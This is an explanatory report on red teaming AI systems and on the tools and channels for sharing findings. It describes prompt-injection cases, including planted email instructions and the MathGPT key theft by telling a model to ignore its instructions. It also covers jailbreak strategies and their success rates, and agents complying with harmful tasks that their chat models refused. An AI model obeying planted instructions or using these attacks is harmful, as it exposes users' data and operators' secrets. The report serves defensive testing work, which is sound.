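Testers can find some serious vulnerabilities in AI systems without any knowledge of models. Microsoft's testers, for example, found an outdated FFmpeg component in a video-processing service. They scanned the services that the application used, then sent the application a malicious m3u8 file, a playlist that tells video software where to fetch its material, and checked the responses for details of internal resources.

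The flaw, server-side request forgery, could also have given the attacker higher privileges in the system. A tester who only typed prompts would have missed it, since the model was working normally. Unlike a prompt injection, it had a straightforward fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the case as an illustration and don't say how often they find such flaws, so it isn't evidence of how much of the risk these flaws account for.

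The paper's second case is an attack on the connection between a user and a model. Outside researchers found they could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the tokens, the fragments of text that a model outputs. The attack exploited no weakness in the model, and only a more secure way of sending the data could stop it.

Many products need both kinds of knowledge. Schulhoff gives the example of MathGPT, a website that asked GPT-3 to write code for a user's maths problem and ran the code on the site's own server. Someone obtained the site's OpenAI access key by telling the model to ignore its instructions and write code that stole the site's secrets. A security tester might have trusted the code because the site's own model had written it. A machine-learning specialist might have tried to train or instruct the model to refuse. Someone with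 both backgrounds would assume that the model will eventually write malicious code, and would run its code in a container, a sealed environment with no access to the key. Business Insider gives containers as an example of what people with combined expertise can contribute.

### Whether simple attacks make the work easier

Machine-learning research has produced mathematical attacks that look hard to learn. Many of them use gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to adjust an input repeatedly until the model gives the desired output. Against a chatbot, the result is often a string of odd characters to paste after a request. The method needs a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide.

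Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. Examples include rewording a request over several turns of conversation and laying text over an image, neither of which requires mathematics. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that got past a machine-learning phishing filter, apparently by design. The attackers used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo. On online forums, handwritten jailbreaks circulate far more widely than computed strings.

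Microsoft's team doesn't publish success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same targets, and the phishing study shows which methods attackers chose, not which were strongest. But attackers' choices may be more useful evidence for a company deciding what to test first. The preference for simple methods could also change. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute it to how little effort it takes to jailbreak most models, so attackers would have more reason to use demanding methods if developers made models harder to jailbreak.

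Simple attacks make it easier to start. A security tester can try a dozen known jailbreaks in an afternoon without studying how models work. But the operation that extracted private user data also relied on handwritten injections, and it took a team that knew what to look for inside the system and in what order to use what they found. A beginner can get a chatbot to misbehave without knowing whether the result matters, how often it would happen or what else it might lead to. Most of the difficulty is now in judging where to aim an attack and what its success means, rather than in producing it.

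This is a reason for a company that rents its model to start with a security tester who is willing to learn some statistics and the common ways models fail. A company that trains its own models has a stronger case for starting with a machine-learning specialist, because attackers could also poison its training data.

### What employers allow testers to do

A capable tester can still achieve little if the employer limits the work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI, recruiting them through social networks and personal referrals. Six worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, and the others included contractors and outside experts. More than half had less than a year's experience, which is consistent with the work being easy to enter.

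The study is more about harmful content than break-ins, and the researchers excluded people whose work didn't involve harm to users. The sample is small and mostly inexperienced, so the study can show how an organisation might obstruct a test, but not how many do, in China or elsewhere. Several of the most striking stories come from one or two people.

Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the product, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and delay. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win because it would save trouble later. Another described a test of AI weather software in which his team used a back door to get in and pause the connected sensors. Leaders told the team to stop, although the defenders had no means of fixing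 the flaw. Clear rules of engagement might have helped, since a client who had agreed to such an attack in advance would at least have had to withdraw permission openly, but they would help less when an employee's own manager wants a clean result.

Regulation narrowed some tests to a checklist. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and discussed only their assigned words. This work doesn't teach testers how to scope a test and teaches them little about how models fail, so a year of it may add little to their skills. An engineer at an e-commerce company said its incentive was only to avoid being the least compliant on AI safety, so it would aim to be the second least.

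Red teams also tended to be junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues found that most employers offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at disturbing material. Automation had done little to reduce this work. Eleven of the 15 participants in the main round of interviews had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or badly suited to their needs.

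One researcher said that working too closely with developers can be an obstacle, because testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and try attacks it already resists. A small company would find this hard to avoid, because its only tester may well sit beside the people who built the product. By contrast, the expert on the government chatbot had a manager who told him to use his imagination and skip any strategy already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky for a model, though reasonable for an old software bug, because an attack that failed last month may work after an update or on the next attempt.

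## Turning a new attack into a test others can run

Running an attack again takes much less skill than finding it, if the finder has written it as code or structured data that other people can run. A company with no red team could then benefit from the work of testers it can't hire. In its May 2026 post *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, which released two internal tools, Microsoft says that a cross-prompt injection that works on one system will often work on a customer service agent or a coding assistant with minor changes. It adds that these lessons tend to stay in the reports of individual engagements. Microsoft doesn't say in the post how often attacks carry over.

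### From a tester's notes to an automatic test

The first record of an attack, such as the scammer's email that led an assistant to put a malicious link in its summary, is the tester's notes. They might list a dozen wordings that failed, the one that worked, the date, the model's version and a guess at why it worked. The notes are the fullest account anyone will write, but they leave out some of what the tester knows. For example, someone who has attacked many assistants may try the mailbox first out of habit and never write down why.

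The tester then writes a structured record of the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues use fields for the system, the actor, the technique and procedure, the weakness and the impact. With this record, a colleague who wasn't there can compare the attack with others, judge how much it matters and repeat it. The record usually leaves out the failed wordings, although they show roughly where the assistant's defences held. It also makes the finding look more certain than it was. The tester will write in the weakness field that the model confused data with instructions, which doesn't explain why one wording worked and a dozen failed.

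A programmer then turns the procedure into a parameterised attack by replacing its fixed details with blanks that a user fills in. Microsoft's documentation for RAMPART, one of the two tools, shows the blanks for a cross-prompt injection: the content to plant, the request that gets the agent to read it, the condition to check for, and a maximum number of exchanges, which is five by default. Another team can then plant the passage in a support ticket instead of an email. This stage removes most of the tester's ability to improvise, because a fixed script sends its next line even after an odd reply that would lead a person to try something else. The surroundings may change too, and an assistant may behave differently when its mailbox holds one test message than when it holds thousands.

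The attack also needs a success criterion. The tester could judge whether a summary was dangerous by reading it, but a program needs a rule based on something it can detect. Checking whether the summary contains the planted web address would miss a summary that gives the scammer's phone number instead, and would count as a success one that quotes the address to warn the user. For an agent that can send mail, checking whether it called the sending function is usually more reliable than checking its words.

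Finally, the team adds the attack to the tests that run whenever someone changes the product, a practice called continuous integration, or CI. Most engineers will now see only a pass or a fail, and a pass can mislead them. Suppose a year later the company adds a spam filter to the test mailbox, and the filter deletes the planted email before the assistant reads it. The test then passes every time, and nobody learns whether the model would still obey the planted text. Teams can recover some of the lost knowledge by linking each test to the record and the notes, and by checking now and then that the planted text still reaches the model.

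### PyRIT and its parts

Microsoft's red team uses a toolkit called PyRIT to automate parts of its testing. PyRIT provides ready-made components for building and scoring attacks. It started as internal scripts in 2022, and Microsoft released it in February 2024. By spring 2026, Microsoft counted 129 contributors and at least 53 datasets. The licence lets anyone use and change the code for free.

Microsoft's documentation, as of May 2026, describes the parts below. The right-hand column applies them to the email finding.

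| Part | What it does | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Connects to the system under test, such as a commercial model, a web service or a custom application | The email assistant |
| Dataset | Holds the starting prompts, called seeds | Versions of the hidden passage |
| Converter | Changes the form of a prompt, in text, audio, images or video | Translates the passage or puts it in a picture |
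| Attack | Sets the strategy, in one message or over several turns | Delivers the email, then asks for a summary |
| Scorer | Judges the reply as true or false, on a scale, by category or by a custom rule | Looks for the planted link |
| Memory | Stores conversations, scores and results in a database | Keeps every attempt, including the failures |

In a typical run, the attack takes a seed, passes it through a converter and sends it to the target. The scorer evaluates the reply, and a multi-turn attack uses that feedback to choose its next prompt. Ready-made strategies include Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, and TAP, which branches into many versions of a prompt and drops the weak ones. These strategies require memory because an attack that continues a conversation has to look up what each side has already sent.

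Microsoft designed PyRIT's parts to be swappable, which gives it most of its value for spreading skills. Twenty seeds, five converters and three targets give 300 combinations, and someone who contributes a sixth converter adds another 60 without knowing anything about the targets. Whoever runs the tests still has to decide which combinations matter for the product.

The names have changed, so a beginner who follows an older tutorial may find that its terms no longer match the software. Microsoft's documentation from January 2025 still used "orchestrators" for the strategies, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* also uses that word. The current documentation also describes scenarios, standard sets of tests that a user can run across many kinds of harm without assembling the parts.

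Microsoft (2024) said its biggest gain from PyRIT was efficiency. In one exercise on a Copilot system, the team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft was describing its own tool, and it reported the number of prompts rather than the number of flaws found. A developer learns little more from a thousand prompts that exploit the same weakness than from the first ten.

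### RAMPART

PyRIT is mainly for security researchers who attack a system after it is built, while Microsoft's *RAMPART* (Risk Assessment & Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming) is for the engineers building it. RAMPART uses PyRIT underneath and works through pytest, a common tool for testing Python software, so an engineer writes an attack scenario in the same form as any other test. Its first release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was version 0.1.0 in May 2026, a number developers usually give to early software.

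The engineer must supply an adapter, a piece of code that lets RAMPART open a session with the agent, send it requests and read its responses. The engineer also chooses the trigger request and the scorer, which RAMPART calls an evaluator, and may have to write code that plants text wherever the agent reads. Microsoft cites OneDrive, its file storage service, as one place RAMPART already supports. RAMPART then plants the text, waits for the agent's search index to pick it up, starts a new session and sends the trigger. After each reply, the scorer checks for the condition, and the run stops early if the attack has succeeded.

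A scorer records only whether something happened, such as whether the agent called a particular tool. That event counts as a failure in an "attack" but as a success in a "probe", which tests for behaviour the agent should show. For example, an agent fails an attack if it follows a hidden instruction to send an email, but passes a probe if it sends an email its user asked for. Teams need both kinds of test, since an agent that refuses to send anything will pass every attack of this kind.

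The quality of the result depends heavily on the adapter. RAMPART labels each result by whether the scorer had access to the agent's tool calls, its tool calls and their side effects, or only its replies. If the adapter passes on only the replies, an agent could delete a file and still pass because its reply looked harmless. Someone therefore has to know the agent well enough to expose the right events. This is ordinary software work, which a small company is more likely to have staff for than red teaming, but it takes time for every agent.

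RAMPART's documentation so far lists only one included attack, cross-prompt injection. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* lists nine categories of harm, including jailbreaks, memory poisoning and hallucination, but these are labels for sorting results. A team can write tests for the other categories if it supplies more of the attack itself. RAMPART also depends on one fixed version of PyRIT, as Microsoft's *Release Process* explains. This makes test results more stable, but improvements to PyRIT reach RAMPART's users only after RAMPART's maintainers move to the newer version.

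### Microsoft's figures on variants and time saved

The figures for RAMPART's attack variants, runs and time saved come from interviews with Siva Kumar, not from the post that announced the tool. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, he says Microsoft's incident responders took one reported vulnerability, used RAMPART to generate 100 variants and tested how potent each was. Engineers then applied fixes and used RAMPART to check them. He says work that would have taken Microsoft's experts weeks "can now be done in hours".

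CyberScoop reports a smaller time saving, with a week of manual work reduced to hours. That work included reproducing the vulnerability, identifying variants, and patching and retesting them. The two accounts may describe different incidents, or one may be a loose version of the other. Help Net Security doesn't report how often the responders ran each variant, or how many variants worked before and after the fix.

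Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have confirmed either figure. The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation covers PyRIT and doesn't test them. It is easy to believe that the tool saves time, because a program can enter 100 variants into an agent faster than a person can type them. The size of the saving is harder to apply to other companies. Microsoft's responders worked near the people who wrote the tool, while a company using it for the first time would have to write an adapter before it saved any time.

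### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs a team needs depends on how often the attack works. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the team needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, a tester needs 59 runs if it works 5% of the time and 149 if it works 2% of the time. An example in Microsoft's *CI Integration* uses only ten runs and passes if at least 80% of them are safe.

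| Attack's true success rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing nothing in ten runs | Chance of passing with at least eight safe runs in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% | 68% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% | 93% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% | 99% |
| 2% | 149 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows that under the 80% rule, an attack that gets a customer's data one time in ten will pass almost every time. The rule makes more sense for flaws like clumsy answers, where an occasional failure is tolerable and the team mainly wants to know if things suddenly get worse. For stolen data or an unauthorised payment, a team needs a stricter threshold and far more runs.

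The documentation is also inconsistent about what the threshold does. It states that a group of runs passes if the share of safe results reaches the threshold, but also that any unsafe result makes the group fail. The two rules agree at the default threshold of 100%, but at 80% they give opposite results when one run in ten is unsafe. The sample output doesn't show which rule applies, because one group has one safe run out of two and the other has two out of two. A team should run a test with a known failure to see which rule its version uses.

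The stricter rule can fail builds at random. With ten runs and no failures allowed, an attack that works 5% of the time will block about 40% of builds, even if nobody has changed the agent. Engineers who see a test fail at random are likely to rerun it until it passes or switch it off. RAMPART also counts technical errors against the pass rate, but leaves them out of the attack success rate, so an agent that crashes in three runs out of ten misses an 80% threshold even if no attack has succeeded.

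A similar calculation applies after a fix. If an attack succeeds in none of 300 runs, the team can solve (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 for p, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with that result, which is just under 1%. After ten clean runs, the limit is about 26%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation.

The 1% limit applies only to that encoded attack on the version of the agent that the team tested, and it may not hold for a passage with different wording. It is also valid only if the runs are independent. If a service stores its replies and returns the same one to repeated requests, 300 runs may provide little more information than one.

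Testing variants of an attack takes more runs. Suppose a team runs each of 100 variants three times and sees no successes. After 300 runs without a success, the average success rate across the variants is probably below about 1%. But a variant that works 30% of the time would still have a 34% chance of failing all three runs, and an attacker needs only one variant that works. To be similarly confident that each variant's success rate is below 1%, the team would need about 30,000 runs. Most teams would do better to run every variant a few times, then use the remaining runs on those that are closest to succeeding or would do the most damage.

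*Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a Microsoft tool that tests an AI agent, generates a policy to block dangerous actions and runs the tests again. The test set, the definition of correct behaviour and the scorer stay the same, so only the policy changes. In the article's example, a billing assistant that should serve only one customer's account handed over another customer's full record in 12 of 40 relevant conversations (30%). The new policy blocked any tool call with the wrong account number, and the failure rate fell to 5.9%.

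No whole number of conversations out of 40 gives 5.9%, so the second count must have used a different total. Two failures in 34 would fit. If that is right, the improvement is probably not due to chance, but the true failure rate after the fix could still be as high as about 17%. Unfortunately, the article doesn't explain the remaining failures, though a check on account numbers should have stopped the most direct route. Microsoft measured usefulness separately, and refusals of legitimate requests fell to zero in all four parts of the test set. Without that measure, an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

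### When an attack meets a different model

An encoded attack works only if the model can decode it. A smaller model may pass a base64 test only because it can't decode the instructions, and the company may lose that accidental protection when it upgrades. Teams should keep the tests their models have always passed and rerun them many times whenever they change models.

The differences between models can be very large. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, ran several existing attack methods against four language models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The success rates for three of the methods were:

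| Method | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny (fixed template) | 91% | 63% | 37% | 14% |
| FewShot (fixed template) | 38% | 42% | 3% | 0% |
| PAIR (rewrites its prompts) | 81% | 60% | 53% | 4% |

The rates show how much one attack's results can vary between models, though all four models are now old and the rates are a poor guide to current products. A company that tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have thought the FewShot template worthless, but the template worked on Llama in 42% of cases. The ranking of the methods also varied, as the fixed Pliny template beat PAIR on three of the models but did worse than PAIR on GPT-4o.

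The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests as a chatbot. When the same model controlled a web browser, it complied with 74% of direct requests, and with all of them once the researchers combined several attacks. In another experiment, a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, though its underlying model had always refused them in chat.

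The survey lists three design choices that made agents more susceptible: putting the user's goal in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), generating actions step by step, and giving the agent a stream of events from its environment. Many useful agents do at least one of these, which is another reason to run encoded attacks against the whole agent, as RAMPART does.

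Some attacks do carry over to other models. The same survey describes a program that repeatedly altered handwritten jailbreak templates and kept the effective ones. The resulting prompts worked on GPT-3.5 and transferred across twelve open and closed models. A team that gets no result from an imported attack should therefore try some variants before dropping it. The most portable part of an attack is usually the idea behind it. The knowledge lost in encoding matters most here, because an engineer adapting the attack needs an explanation of the suspected weakness as well as the prompt text.

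### Known attacks and new ones

Rerunning an encoded attack is a form of regression testing, which checks that a change to a product hasn't brought back an old fault. Small teams also need discovery, the search for faults that nobody has recorded, but encoding mainly helps with regression testing. Microsoft's announcement says that once a team has encoded a finding, the issue is "permanently covered" and never silently returns. That is fair for the exact attack in the test, but the weakness could return in an attack worded differently, or sent through a calendar invitation instead of an email, and the test would still pass.

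Microsoft's documentation explains how RAMPART can generate many versions of a planted text, save them for later runs and put them in Word documents. This can reveal wordings that the original tester never tried. But all the variants start from the same idea, so a hundred versions of a hidden instruction are unlikely to help a team find an outdated video component or an approval step that users click through without reading.

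Developers can also tune their products to pass a fixed library, often without intending to. An engineer who sees a failing test might add a filter that catches the planted text. The pass rate goes up, but the product may be just as open to a passage that the filter doesn't recognise. If the library is public, a model developer can train on the same requests that its customers will use for testing. PyRIT's datasets, for example, include well-known collections such as HarmBench and AdvBench.

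The billing demonstration has a mild form of this problem. The tool generated the policy from the failures in a set of tests and then scored it on the same tests. Keeping the tests fixed was the right way to find out what the policy changed, but a second set of conversations, which the policy generator had never used, would have better predicted how the policy would perform with real customers. A small company can do something similar with little extra work by setting aside a fifth of its variants and running them only before a release. Once engineers have used those variants to debug the product, the company needs new ones.

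A library also becomes less useful as attackers change their methods. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that measurements of a model's robustness quickly go out of date, because benchmarks lack new attacks and attackers retune or combine old ones into stronger versions. Engineers usually add each published attack by hand. They have to understand the paper, adapt the method to their own tools and check that it performs as reported, so new attacks reach test suites weeks or months late.

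### Adding attacks from research papers automatically

Researchers have tried to use AI agents for this job. AutoRedTeamer, a system by Zhou and colleagues, has one agent that maintains a library of attacks and another that uses it to test a model. The first agent searches an academic database for papers from the past year. It ranks them by how new their methods are, how much those methods differ from the ones already in the library, and how well they reportedly work. It then writes code for methods that need no access to a model's internals, and proposes new combinations of ideas from several papers.

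Each candidate must pass a trial on part of HarmBench. If it succeeds in fewer than 30% of cases, the agent revises it. Successful attacks join the library, and the system tracks how well each one works, alone and in combination, so it can choose better attacks later. The 30% threshold keeps broken code out but also favours attacks that work often. A method that succeeds 5% of the time on a well-defended product could still be a serious threat to a company with many users.

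AutoRedTeamer succeeded in 82% of cases against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the best other automated method. It also did much better than the others against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 28%. It tied with AutoDAN-Turbo, another system that develops its own strategies, on Mixtral, but did worse than AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o, with 69% compared with 76%. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless say in a caption that their system had higher success rates on all the models.

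Preparing it for testing took 82 model queries, compared with 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. These rates reflect the whole system, including how it selects and combines attacks, so they don't show how much the newly added attacks contributed. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company.

Jailbreak Foundry, published by a different group in 2026, focuses on reproducing published attacks accurately. One model reads the paper and writes a plan that preserves the attack's prompts word for word. A second model writes the code, and a third checks it against the plan line by line, since small changes in a prompt can greatly affect a jailbreak. The system then runs the attack under the paper's conditions, as far as possible, and compares its success rate with the one the paper reported.

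Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks in this way, in an average of 28 minutes each. The copies' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this average understates the differences because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

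If a copy falls more than ten points short of the published rate, an agent gets one more chance to improve it, and the system keeps the new version if it does at least as well. The procedure has no such correction for a copy that does too well, so the average will tend to drift upwards. A copy that beats the published rate is in some respect a different attack, which matters to a researcher comparing methods but is hardly a problem for a company that wants strong tests.

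The system had access to the original researchers' code for 22 of the 30 attacks. Papers often leave out details such as how the attack formats its prompts, how many retries it allows or which settings the model used, and a missing detail can change the success rate. Red teams lose the same kind of detail when they turn their notes into a record, although papers are meant to let strangers repeat the work. About 82.5% of the code in a typical reproduced attack was shared with the others, which suggests that much of the work of encoding an attack is connecting to models, keeping logs and judging replies rather than writing the attack itself.

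Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same requests and scorer, and again found sharp differences between the models. None of the ten is among today's strongest. The attacks were all jailbreaks from papers that report results on one of two public sets of harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the system can encode an injection against an agent with its own mailbox and tools. That would require an adapter and a place to plant the text, and a model can't get either from a paper.

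Systems like these could save a small team much of the work of keeping up with research, although someone would still have to decide which attacks apply to its product. They also depend on attacks being published. If a red team finds a new way to make an email assistant act against its user and describes it only in a confidential report to the client, an agent that reads papers can't add it to a library.

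## Sharing attack findings between organisations

A red team's report usually goes to the client that paid for it or the colleagues who built the product. Other companies with the same weakness benefit only if someone passes the finding on. Channels for sharing findings differ mainly in who can see them. Anyone can read a public catalogue, but its entries tend to be general. Members of a closed exchange can swap working attacks, but few organisations can join. A private report to a developer can contain every detail, though other companies may never see it.

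### Public catalogues

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, which is free to read. The catalogue groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal and includes countermeasures and case studies. A firm building an email assistant can look up indirect prompt injection and learn how others have used it and what might reduce the risk. To test its own assistant, the firm would still have to write the hidden instructions, plant them where the assistant will read them, and decide what counts as a successful attack.

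MITRE also collects reports of real incidents. Sixteen organisations supported the 2024 programme that expanded ATLAS and launched this collection, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2* (2025). A record can cover the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) explains that the records build on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, so security teams don't need a separate system for AI.

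Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. MITRE says it will consider each submitter's organisation for membership. A small company could therefore join if it has an incident to report and someone who recognised it as an attack on AI. Anonymity should make victims more willing to report, but it may also hide the name of the product, which other customers would most want to know.

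For 2025, MITRE planned to share incidents faster and to produce vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce. There appears to be no public count of the incidents shared so far, so it is hard to tell how much organisations use the scheme.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition. OWASP's red-teaming guide, also from 2025, covers the model, the application around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use. The list and the guide are free and are probably the easiest starting point for a security tester new to AI. They describe kinds of problem and ways to test for them, but a firm can't look up whether a particular product is vulnerable.

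The AI Vulnerability Database, another public project, comes closer to recording individual findings. It distinguishes vulnerabilities, which are general ways AI systems can fail, from reports, which give evidence of a particular failure.

### Why software's numbering system fits AI poorly

Software security has a well-established public list of individual flaws, called CVE and operated by MITRE. Each entry has its own number and describes one flaw in particular versions of a product. An administrator can compare the list with the software the company runs and fix a listed flaw by installing the corrected version. A companion list, CWE, names general types of weakness, and thousands of CVE entries can belong to one type.

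This system works well for flaws such as the outdated FFmpeg component that Microsoft's testers found in a video service. The hidden passage in the scammer's email is much harder to number. If an incident responder generates 100 variants of the passage and 30 of them work, the list could gain one entry or 30. The affected version may also be unclear, because the supplier can change a rented model without the customer changing any code. Someone who tries the attack ten times to confirm the entry may see it fail every time, even if the attack is real.

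It is also unclear when such an entry should close. A corrected version usually removes a software flaw, but further training may only reduce a prompt injection's success rate, for example from 20% to 2%. Lists of software flaws have no agreed success rate below which a flaw counts as fixed.

Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unpatchable AI flaw as a class. They compare the class to a CWE entry and each specific implementation of the attack to a CVE entry. The table applies this idea to the two examples, defining an instance by the affected product.

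| | Old video component | Hidden instruction in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Server-side request forgery | Indirect prompt injection |
| Instance | The flaw in particular versions of FFmpeg | The flaw in one assistant's summaries, with a given model and set of permissions |
| What could close the instance | Installing a corrected version | Removing live links from summaries, or getting the success rate below an agreed limit |
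| What could close the class | Nothing, though programmers know how to avoid the mistake | Nothing yet known |

The main advantage is that an organisation can record progress without claiming to have solved prompt injection. The maker of the email assistant could close its own entry after removing live links, while the class stayed open to warn others. A buyer could ask a supplier which instances it had tested for and what it had done about them, which would be more useful than asking whether the product was safe from prompt injection.

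However, the paper covers the proposal in only one recommendation and does not define "specific implementation". Counting each wording of an attack separately would quickly fill a catalogue with near-duplicates. Counting by product, as in the table, is more useful to customers but could hide differences between two companies that give the same assistant different permissions. A workable record would probably need the product, the route the attack takes, the permissions involved, and a success rate with the number of attempts. A good structured record of an attack already includes most of these details, so the extra work would be getting organisations to agree on them.

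### Reporting a flaw to its developer

In coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed delay. The delay gives the recipient time to confirm the flaw, work on a fix and protect users before attackers can read the details. Sinha and colleagues say the organisation that owns the system should publish a disclosure policy, grant reasonable legal protection to people testing in good faith, and let them publish after a grace period. They say the red team should stay within the agreed limits and report what it finds under that policy. Both need to know in advance who will contact any other affected companies.

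That last duty is easy to neglect with AI. Suppose an outside tester finds the email injection. The assistant's maker can change how it displays summaries, and the model's developer can train the model to resist such injections. But dozens of other companies may use the same model to read email, and the tester can't know which ones. The developer knows its customers but may not know which of them let the model read messages from strangers.

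Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched the vulnerability. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this, but they don't say whether anyone had warned Google before the release. The case shows that a private report can lead one company to fix a vulnerability while another company's customers remain exposed, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

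*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone a flaw may affect, since one jailbreak can work on models from several developers. The paper also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes with safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. An independent tester who notices a flaw while using a chatbot usually can't negotiate such terms in a contract, as a large security firm can, and may decide that reporting the flaw isn't worth the risk.

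Disclosure delays are harder to set when a flaw has no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and coordination among more parties, especially for open models, whose developers can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. But a longer delay keeps customers unaware of the flaw for longer. If the developer can't promise a fix by the end of the delay, the time is better spent working out what customers can do themselves, such as cutting an agent's permissions, and telling them to do it.

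Companies in the US can also report to CISA, which works with businesses and foreign governments through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). CISA (2025) published a voluntary playbook that explains how to share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities through the JCDC and what the agency does with it. Partners can use an encrypted web form, but CISA also asks them to email a representative (*JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet*, 2025). Reporting to CISA may be the simplest option for a firm that knows nobody at an affected developer.

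The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports much of the exchange of attack information between companies and the US government. It protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. It will expire in December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A lapse would most affect companies without lawyers to advise them on what they may still share.

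### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, runs the best-documented closed exchange. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The Forum then set up legal and technical arrangements so that members could share candidly without giving away intellectual property or breaking competition law.

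The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members may share: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data; threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, for example in their own red teaming or to improve their defences.

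The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Forum argues that vague schemes produce reports that lack context and waste recipients' time, and that may not reach the people who need them. It adds that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A developer is more likely to send a working jailbreak to five rivals bound by the same rules than to thousands of strangers. This is a good reason to keep raw attacks within a small group, though it doesn't explain why others shouldn't get tests based on them.

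*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks, as well as security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. The Forum, which is reporting on its own scheme, says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it doesn't say how many attacks were shared or give an example of a product that changed as a result. Outsiders also can't tell whether every member contributes or one or two supply most of the material.

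As of May 2026, sharing was a pilot among the six members. The Forum planned to extend it to other developers of advanced models and was looking at arrangements with governments. It also intended to distribute more safety tools across the industry. A company that rents a model for its customer service desk doesn't qualify for the pilot or the planned expansion, so it is more likely to benefit from the tools.

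### The US plan for an AI exchange

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a hub where organisations in the same sector exchange warnings about threats, as in banking or water. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In principle such a centre could serve the hospitals and utilities that use AI as well as the companies that develop it.

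In February 2026, the plan for an AI information-sharing centre was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official. He told reporters that he knew of no launch date and that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The government does not appear to have launched the centre since then, so it is too early to say who could join or what its records would contain.

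The name has already caused some confusion, because a separate organisation calling itself the AI-ISAC announced its launch at the Kennedy Space Center in October 2025. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), the organisation offers intelligence on threats from undersea to space. It appears to have no connection with the federal plan, which still had no launch date in February 2026.

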